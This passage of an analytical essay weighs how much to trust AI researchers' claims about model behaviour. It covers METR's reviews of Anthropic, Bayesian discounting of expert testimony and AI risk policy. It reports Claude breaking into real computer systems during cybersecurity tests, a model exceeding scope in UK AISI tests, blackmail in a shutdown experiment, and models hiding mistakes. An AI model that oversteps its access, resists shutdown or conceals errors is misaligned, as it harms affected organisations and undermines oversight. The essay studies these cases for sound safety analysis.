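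Even so, METR's work gave the public a new check on Anthropic by people who don't work there. They confirmed that the private evidence exists, drew their own conclusion from it, and could compare what the company said in public with what it said in private. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

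METR could not let other researchers form their own interpretations of the evidence. That is a serious loss, because METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. So people can have private evidence and still not know the answer. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, adds that experts start from such different assumptions about how AI research works that new data may not settle their disagreements.

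Anthropic could also limit the evaluators' work. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion. The answer would have helped people judge Amodei's warning that safety work is falling behind.

All of this evidence concerns the speed of research. Evidence about how models behave seems easier to share, probably because it reveals less about how to build a competing model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside AI companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to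 its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, likewise reported no redactions, although they had seen only Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication. So a researcher who says "you would agree with me if you had seen how these models behave" has less excuse for withholding the evidence than one who is protecting a training method.

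Insiders may also not know what is in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had held those transcripts for about seven months without knowing what they contained, and staff found them in August only because they were assembling material for METR, an outside organization. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

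### Whether anyone else does better

Researchers who build the models might still deserve the most trust if everyone else had made worse predictions. Few people in any group have made dated, checkable predictions about AI behavior, so comparing the groups has to rely partly on their predictions about the pace of AI progress.

According to Amodei, alignment theorists have argued for at least twenty years that capable systems will tend to seek power. The same reasoning suggests that a system will resist being switched off, and Claude's blackmail in the shutdown experiment is the sort of behavior the theorists expected. This should count as a successful prediction, though a weak one, because the theorists didn't say when or how often such behavior would occur, and the experimenters had constructed the situation.

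Their clearest miss is about timing, though it isn't yet clear whether the original forecast or its revision was wrong. In December 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters published a revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that moved their timeline back by roughly three to five years. Less than a year later, Mowshowitz judged from METR's assessment that AI's speedup of research was several months ahead of the original scenario, which may turn out to be more accurate than the revision. But sorenj, a LessWrong contributor who also found the scenario roughly on track, observed that events had so far tested only the part that was easy to predict.

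Academic critics have mostly attacked the evidence for other people's predictions. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, for example, object that the strong scaling hypothesis can't be tested, and that objection can be correct without predicting anything. The organizers of the Inverse Scaling Prize came closer to making a checkable forecast. They were right that the larger models of the time would do worse at some tasks, but extending those trends would have produced several wrong predictions.

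METR's record on predicting acceleration is mixed. In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research became fully automated, and by the autumn METR was measuring what looked like one. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

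Evaluators have done more to discover bad behavior than to predict it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, in which the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute deserves credit for reporting this, but it presumably hadn't expected it, since it had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was its standard practice in such tests until then.

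Builders' records are similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both in documents published with earlier models, but it didn't foresee that they would lead Claude into other organizations' computers.

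Roughly speaking, then, nobody has a better record than the builders, but that doesn't make the builders' predictions good. If four doctors have all done little better than chance at predicting the course of a new disease, a patient has no reason to rely heavily on any of their forecasts, even if one doctor has examined far more cases. That doctor's description of the symptoms is still the one to consult, and builders' descriptions of what current models do deserve the same attention.

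### What the speakers stand to gain

A company that says its models are safe can go on selling them. Critics can worry about this without accusing anyone of lying, because a company can choose the more comfortable of two true statements. "Not yet by a factor of 2" looks like an example. METR also concluded in May that Anthropic's earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk.

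But METR has also backed the company. In March, METR (2026) compared another Anthropic risk report with the unredacted version and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, though METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In these cases, Anthropic's interest in reassuring people may have affected what it emphasized and how rigorous it was more than its overall conclusion.

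Critics also say companies gain from alarm because it advertises the power of their products. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's striking figures on AI-written code were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic had also said it would slow down or pause only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same, so the promise doesn't restrict the company unless they agree.

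This is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims about its own speed. METR did so to some extent and found a substantial acceleration, though a far smaller one than an investor might have imagined from the figures about code. The charge also fits some warnings much better than others. OpenAI gave up a planned release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic told potential customers that its models had broken into real systems and that the models' own dispositions were partly to blame, which gave those customers a reason not to trust the models with their computers. Evaluators take risks too, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

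A claim that goes against the speaker's interest carries more weight because the speaker is unlikely to make it unless it is true. The likelihood ratio measures this weight as how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would call a model safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. The ratio is about 1.6, so the announcement is weak evidence that the model is safe. If the company would announce a break-in 50 percent of the time when one had happened and 1 percent of the time when none had, the ratio would be 50, and the announcement would be strong evidence of a break-in.

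Only the admission deserves extra weight. In the same announcement, Anthropic described improvements to its security and alignment work, and those claims serve its interests. Some admissions also hurt a company less than they seem to. The UK institute had already published its own report on Mythos 5, so Anthropic could hardly have kept that incident quiet. A general warning about future superhuman AI also does a company much less harm than admitting that one of its products did something specific and bad, and the warning can make the company sound important.

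### When rivals agree

Agreement between competitors might ease the concern about self-interest. Pachocki and Amodei issued warnings six days apart in September 2026, and OpenAI gains little by making Anthropic's chief executive look right. The second warning would count as much as the first if their judgments were independent. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, and each expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two independent endorsements multiply the odds by 9 and raise the chance to 69 percent. If the second expert is only repeating what both learned from the same source, the odds only triple and the chance rises to 43 percent.

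Leading AI researchers are somewhere between these cases. Amodei and his co-founders came from OpenAI, and Christiano, Amodei's former co-author, recently joined OpenAI's board. The companies train similar kinds of networks on much of the same public text, and use many of the same methods to shape and test them. If models learn to pass those tests without being trustworthy, researchers at every company will agree with each other because the same encouraging results misled them all. Outside suppliers can also spread mistakes. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in tests built by a single partner, and any other company that used the same faulty setup would also have wrongly believed that its models were offline.

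Evaluators are not entirely separate from this group. Donations fund METR, but AI companies provide the access and computing it needs. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which was the right way to handle it. The problem will recur, because AI companies want to hire people who know how to evaluate advanced models.

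Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Repeatable tests are especially useful here because someone with a different background and no former colleagues at any of the companies can run them and get a different answer.

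## How far should a listener discount a claim about behavior?

Few listeners can test an advanced model themselves, so when a researcher describes how one will behave, they have to decide how far to change their minds. One workable way is to split the statement into separate claims, look at the track record and evidence behind each, estimate how much the researcher's word adds, and check which way the discount should move them.

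### Splitting the statement

Imagine that the head of research at an AI company, famous for early work on scaling laws, gives a conference this warning:

> Our next model will reach a loss of 0.70. It will do a month of an engineer's work without help, and it will be ready by next summer. It will also hide its mistakes from the people checking its work. Nobody knows how to train that out of a system this capable, and if we go on like this we will lose control.

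The warning combines six separate claims, about loss, capability, timing, disposition, the difficulty of alignment, and the outcome for humanity.

A rival with exactly the same record on scaling could agree about the loss, the engineering work and the date. That rival might still expect the model to admit its mistakes, think alignment has turned out to be ordinary engineering, and conclude that people will stay in control. Because both speakers have been equally successful with scaling, that success can't help anyone choose between them where they differ.

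Listeners should watch for words like "so" and "because", which often hide a change of subject. Someone who says "loss is still falling, so we will soon lose control" has moved from a claim about scaling to a claim about safety. Listeners should also note any conditions attached to a warning. If a speaker warns of harm "if we go on like this", and the company then changes course and nothing bad happens, that outcome doesn't make the warning wrong.

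Splitting a statement into separate claims can also mislead, because a skeptic can make almost any prediction look absurd by dividing it into enough steps. Suppose a listener gives the six claims probabilities of 95, 70, 60, 40, 50 and 30 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Their product, about 2 percent, is the probability that all six claims are true. But people could also lose control of a model that arrived a year late or had never hidden a mistake, so the risk of losing control could be much higher.

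### Checking each claim

The table sets out what forecasters have managed so far with each kind of claim, and what result would count against the imaginary speaker.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker expects | Record of such forecasts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.70 | Close forecasts from far smaller models | A final loss well away from 0.70 |
| Capability | A month of an engineer's work | Good over short distances, if smaller models already show some of the skill | The model fails most month-long projects |
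| Timing | Ready by next summer | Company leaders have expected progress slightly too soon | Summer ends without the model |
| Disposition | It will hide its mistakes | Some success with finished models and small fine-tuning runs, little with new generations | Audits of real use find that it reports its mistakes |
| Alignment difficulty | Nobody can train this out | None for systems far more capable than today's | A training method removes the habit and keeps working in stronger models |
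| Outcome | People lose control | None | Very little, short of many years of safe use |

These records describe the field as a whole, and a particular speaker may have a better one. A researcher who published expected rates of misbehavior before three releases, and was about right each time, would deserve more credit than most on the disposition claim. The record has to involve the same kind of claim, or one that meets the conditions for transfer.

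The listener should then look for evidence that doesn't depend on who is speaking. The conference speaker gave none for the claim about hiding mistakes. An audit finding that the current model hid mistakes in 3 percent of sessions, up from 1 percent for the previous model, would have been stronger evidence than the speaker's biography. Listeners could then have asked how the auditors chose the sessions and whether the model could detect the audit.

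A speaker who can't name any result that would count against a claim may still be right. But nobody can build a track record on such claims, so the listener can judge them only by the arguments for them.

People often discount someone whose warnings haven't come true, which can be a mistake. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a patient who wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, the doctor will look foolish every time until a dose does harm. A doctor who says "we don't know" hasn't made a false prediction, and several harmless doses don't show that a larger one is safe. But a doctor who objects to every dose doesn't help the patient find the dangerous one. Similarly, a researcher who calls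 every new model a threat, or calls every one safe, doesn't help listeners tell which models are dangerous.

### How much the speaker's word adds

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Let $p$ be the probability that the listener gives a claim before hearing the speaker, and let $r$ be the speaker's reliability on claims of that kind. Reliability here means that the speaker would make the claim with probability $r$ if it were true and with probability $1-r$ if it were false. After hearing it, the listener should believe it with probability

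$$P = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured $r$ for any real researcher on claims about behavior.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the next model will hide its mistakes. In 1,000 such cases, the claim would be true 200 times and false 800 times. A speaker who was 95 percent reliable about such claims, as a scaling researcher might be about loss, would make the claim in 190 of the true cases and 40 of the false ones. The claim would be true in 190 of the 230 cases where the speaker made it, so the listener should raise their estimate to about 83 percent.

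If the speaker is only 60 percent reliable about behavior, they would make the claim in 120 of the 200 true cases and 320 of the 800 false ones. The claim would then be true in 120 of 440 cases, or about 27 percent. Lowering the reliability from 95 to 60 percent reduces the likelihood ratio from 19 to 1.5. A listener who mistakenly used the speaker's 95 percent reliability on loss would estimate the probability at 83 percent instead of 27.

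The listener may not know whether the speaker's skill carries over. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it carries over in full and a 70 percent chance that the speaker is only 60 percent reliable. The speaker's overall reliability is then

$$r = 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.60 = 0.705$$

and the formula gives about 37 percent.

The chance that the skill has carried over falls from 30 to 18 percent once the listener hears the claim, because the listener thought the claim unlikely and a less reliable speaker makes unlikely claims more often. Such a speaker makes them in 440 of the 1,000 cases, rather than 230. Averaging the two earlier answers with weights of 0.3 for 83 percent and 0.7 for 27 percent ignores this drop, so the result, about 44 percent, is too high.

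The result depends heavily on that chance. A 10 percent chance leaves the listener at 30 percent, a 60 percent chance at 52 percent, and even a 90 percent chance at only 73 percent.

Evidence from an audit enters the calculation in the same way. If an audit result is eight times as likely when the model will hide its mistakes as when it won't, it raises the probability that the model will hide them from 20 percent to 67 percent. Updating again on the opinion of a speaker who is 60 percent reliable would raise it to 75 percent, but this counts the audit twice if the opinion is based on it.

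If a speaker would make the claim whether or not it was true, perhaps because it helps the company, the claim gives the listener no evidence and the listener's estimate stays at 20 percent.

### When ten experts agree

Speakers who are each only slightly reliable can be very convincing together if they make a claim independently. If ten speakers are each 60 percent reliable, each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The listener can multiply the ten ratios to get about 58, which raises a probability of 20 percent to about 94 percent.

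Agreement among ten speakers is weaker evidence if they didn't reach their conclusions independently. Suppose all ten rely on the same set of tests, which gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and each speaker reads the results correctly 90 percent of the time. If the claim starts with a 20 percent probability of being true, one speaker's endorsement raises that to about 26 percent, and endorsements from all ten raise it to about 27 percent. The other nine only confirm what the tests showed, and more speakers wouldn't help, because nobody who relies on the tests alone can be more reliable than the tests.

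Counting sources of evidence is therefore more useful than counting speakers. If the ten speakers draw on three independent sources, each 60 percent reliable, their agreement is worth about 46 percent.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this objection to pooled forecasts of AI disaster in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). Averaging many forecasts removes individual errors, but it can't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. They add that published estimates can anchor later ones. Forecasters can now look up the median from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and they may start from it and make small adjustments. Their estimates would then converge even if nobody had learned anything new.

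The listener also has to count the people who disagree. If ten independent speakers make the claim and eight equally reliable ones deny it, the denials cancel eight of the assertions, and the remaining two raise the claim's probability to 36 percent. Someone who reads a headline about a warning from ten leading researchers doesn't learn how many others would have refused to sign it.

### Which way the discount goes

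Both imaginary speakers now address the same listener, who initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model will hide its mistakes. One speaker warns that it will, and the other assures the listener that it won't. The table shows the listener's estimate after hearing each speaker alone.

| Speaker's reliability | After the warning | After the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 1% |
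| 70.5% (a 30% chance that the full skill carries over) | 37% | 9% |
| 60% | 27% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |

The more heavily the listener discounts either speaker, the closer the estimate stays to its starting value of 20 percent. Discounting a warning reduces how much worry it adds, but never makes the listener less worried than before hearing it. Someone who treats scaling researchers' warnings as evidence that models will behave well, because those researchers have no special insight into behavior, has mistakenly lowered the estimate below 20 percent.

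A warning would lower the listener's estimate below 20 percent only if the speaker were wrong more often than right. A warning from someone who is 40 percent reliable would lower it to 14 percent, the same as an assurance from someone who is 60 percent reliable. A few people may be that unreliable, but a listener needs evidence to say so, such as a long list of warnings that turned out wrong more often than chance would explain.

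A listener who discounts the assurance is more worried than one who believes it, but only because they keep the worry they already had. Discounting it gives them no new evidence that the model is dangerous, though it can feel that way. A listener who hears both speakers and thinks them equally reliable ends up at exactly 20 percent.

(The warning moves the estimate much further than the assurance only because the listener began by thinking that the model would probably be honest. For a listener who started at 80 percent, the assurance would have the larger effect.)

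The formula suits flat statements that something will or won't happen. Careful speakers often give a probability instead, and whether it is alarming depends on the probability the listener already had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. They say this is about a thousand times as high as any figure they would call techno-optimistic. If a speaker all three trusted had said 15 percent, Khan would have had no reason to change her estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have had to raise theirs a great deal.

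### Where the starting estimate comes from

Returning to an earlier estimate of 20 percent is useful only if that estimate was reasonable. For a claim about models hiding mistakes, the listener can start with how often current models do it, but they have no similar starting point for a claim that AI will destroy humanity.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander shows how little past cases help in estimating the risk from AI. One person can argue that people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed everyone, so the risk is close to zero. Another can argue that more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, so the risk is close to 100 percent. Choosing between these comparisons is as hard as estimating the risk in the first place.

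Narayanan and Kapoor build a broader argument on this problem. They say a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate the probability from a trusted model of how the world works. The third way is to offer a personal judgment and ask for trust, usually by pointing to a good track record.

Astronomers can justify their estimates of how often a large asteroid will hit Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Scaling researchers extrapolate in a similar way when they forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. But researchers have no record of smaller extinctions caused by AI from which to estimate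 the chance of a large one.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation much like anyone else's. One example was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

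They don't think a good record can make these estimates credible. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should start expecting aliens. They accept that skill at predicting when AI will reach various milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. But a scaling researcher's record would no more support predictions of catastrophe than the election forecaster's record would support the prediction about aliens.

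Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show who estimates rare disasters well. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million disaster 10,000 times as likely as it is. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes the forecaster as a model's loss does, it would take about a hundred million.

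Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes far outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. That is far fewer than a trillion but still impractical, since the tournament had only 172.

Other parts of their case are weaker. They say that if anyone's estimates deserve attention, the superforecasters' low ones do, because trained forecasters have done better than subject experts in past research. But they wrote this before the tournament's first questions about AI progress resolved, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts on those questions.

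They also discuss only reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as the tendency of people who worry about AI to enter the field. They explain that the burden of justifying high estimates falls on advocates of restrictive laws. This is a reasonable principle for deciding when a government may limit people's freedom, but it doesn't give a listener any reason to think the risk is low.

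### Does ignorance favor calm or caution?

Readers could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the probabilities and still draw opposite conclusions about danger. Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the inference that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press either, and that people were right to go ahead with both. Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Hardly anyone would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

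Alexander is right about the fallacy, but his rule of assigning 50 percent under complete ignorance doesn't work either. A listener who knows nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, rule everyone or leave everyone alone can't assign 50 percent to each, since only one of them can happen. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a high or a low probability. Alexander reached his own estimate of 33 percent for human extinction by thinking about the question at length, and a listener should ask him for his reasons.

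Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy outright, because they say governments should act on the risk. But in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project reads their later work as setting aside misalignment because it is "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It objects that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk, is not so different. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

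The AI Futures writers compare the dispute to the first weeks of Covid-19, when some people correctly predicted a pandemic by extending the growth curve. Others objected that this required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well outside China, and that most alarming predictions fail. The writers acknowledge that one could instead pick a false alarm, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. Also, people could already count Covid cases, unlike escapes by AI systems from human control.

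Some people go further and treat unpredictability itself as the danger. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI develops abilities even its developers don't expect, and that this makes it different enough from earlier technologies to justify extraordinary rules, including keeping some products off the market.

Thompson's argument has some merit. A developer can prepare for a danger it expects, so an unexpected danger of the same size will usually do more harm. But some surprises are good, and Thompson needs a reason to think that the bad ones will be more frequent or harder to reverse. Anthropic's accidental break-ins into real computer systems, which the company didn't foresee, support the argument better than the general observation that AI is surprising.

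### What counts as enough evidence

*Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) is a partly sympathetic reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, written about two years later. Cotra is very worried about AI and strongly disagrees with them about the risk, but she thinks scientists, like courts, are right to exclude some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use. A jury has to ignore rumors about a defendant, even though rumors are sometimes true, because a system that admitted them would do more harm. She expects that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass sensible AI laws.

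Politicians already appeal to such standards when they consider AI. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), California governor Gavin Newsom and several of the state's members of Congress argued against a state AI bill by pointing out that it was meant to reduce future risks nobody had observed.

Cotra worries that high standards take time to meet. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. She thinks there is a serious chance that a similar delay with AI would be fatal. Her colleagues at METR have seen evidence go out of date quickly. In their randomized trial, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When they tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because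 they didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI.

The formula helps explain how scientific evidence can produce agreement when expert opinion can't. Suppose one person gives a claim 2 percent and another gives it 20 percent. An endorsement from a speaker who is 60 percent reliable moves them to 3 and 27 percent, so they still disagree about as much as before. An experiment whose result is a hundred times as likely if the claim is true moves them to 67 and 96 percent, so both think it is probably true. Cotra wants scientists to find evidence this strong, which can bring people together wherever they started. She thinks there is a chance of reaching a consensus on AI strong enough to support serious technical standards in time, partly because agents have already lied and cheated in thousands of public examples.

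Her comparison with courts also shows why one standard can't serve every purpose. A jury may be right to acquit someone whom a parent would be right not to hire as a babysitter, even if they agree on the probability of guilt. They act differently because a wrongful conviction is a disaster for the defendant, while a parent who turns down an innocent babysitter only has to find another.

### Acting on a discounted claim

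To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, the listener needs to know what it costs and what it would prevent, as well as how likely the danger is. If a harm would cost $H$, has probability $p$, and a precaution would prevent a fraction $f$ of it, the precaution pays for itself on average when

$$p \times f \times H > C$$

where $C$ is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose a model that hides its mistakes would cost its users $2 billion, and another two months of testing would cost $100 million and prevent half of the damage. The testing is worthwhile if the chance that the model hides its mistakes is above 10 percent. Using the figures for a speaker who is 60 percent reliable, a company that had heard only the warning would estimate that chance at 27 percent, and one that had heard only the assurance would estimate it at 14 percent. Both should do the testing. The second company would skip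 it only if it accepted the assurance without discounting it and lowered its estimate to 1 percent.

Suppose canceling the model would prevent all of the damage but cost $1 billion. Canceling is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is above 50 percent, so a company that puts the chance at 27 percent after discounting the warning should not cancel, while one that puts it at 83 percent should. The more a precaution costs, the more a company needs to trust the person recommending it. Listeners should therefore be most careful about borrowed credibility when a speaker asks for something drastic or says that cheap precautions are unnecessary.

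This calculation stops being useful if the possible loss is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. Even a tiny probability of extinction would then justify any precaution, however unreliable the source of the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

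The effect of a precaution is also uncertain. A drastic measure might fail, or even make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about restrictions needs the same scrutiny as a researcher's claim about catastrophe.

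They have since given reasons that listeners can assess. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they argue that limits on who can have advanced AI would hold only briefly, because the methods are widely known and rivals catch up within months. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could then expose an unprepared society to the danger all at once. They would rather governments invested in resilience, making society better able to withstand harm from any source. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA or help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software.

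Those measures are useful whether the risk from AI is large or small, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on them. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on government preparedness, likewise treats deep uncertainty as a reason to strengthen the state's ability to respond to many possible futures. But resilience mostly addresses misuse by people, and better DNA screening, for example, would do little about a model that deceives the company training it.

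Narayanan and Kapoor would also demand stronger justification for a rule that addresses harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model would probably do all three. A law requiring companies to publish their test results would do much less of this, so it needs less support from forecasts.

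Giving a grave warning and proposing a modest law can therefore be consistent. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes Amodei for doing this in January 2026, when he warned of a catastrophe for civilization and recommended starting with transparency laws. Amodei reasoned that these laws would produce the evidence needed for stricter ones. That makes sense if there is time to collect the evidence and act on it, but less sense for someone who thinks there is a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years. The criticism is therefore partly fair.

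How long it is safe to wait depends on whether trouble will be visible early. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, think that this year's break-ins by AI agents support their view that it will be. The agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise during a model's testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

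Those admissions make them more credible as observers, but the incidents are weaker evidence than they seem. People could learn only from the agents they caught, and Anthropic overlooked one break-in for months. Expecting later, more capable agents to also reveal themselves in time means predicting both their dispositions and their abilities. If that prediction is wrong, a government that waits for clear evidence could act too late.
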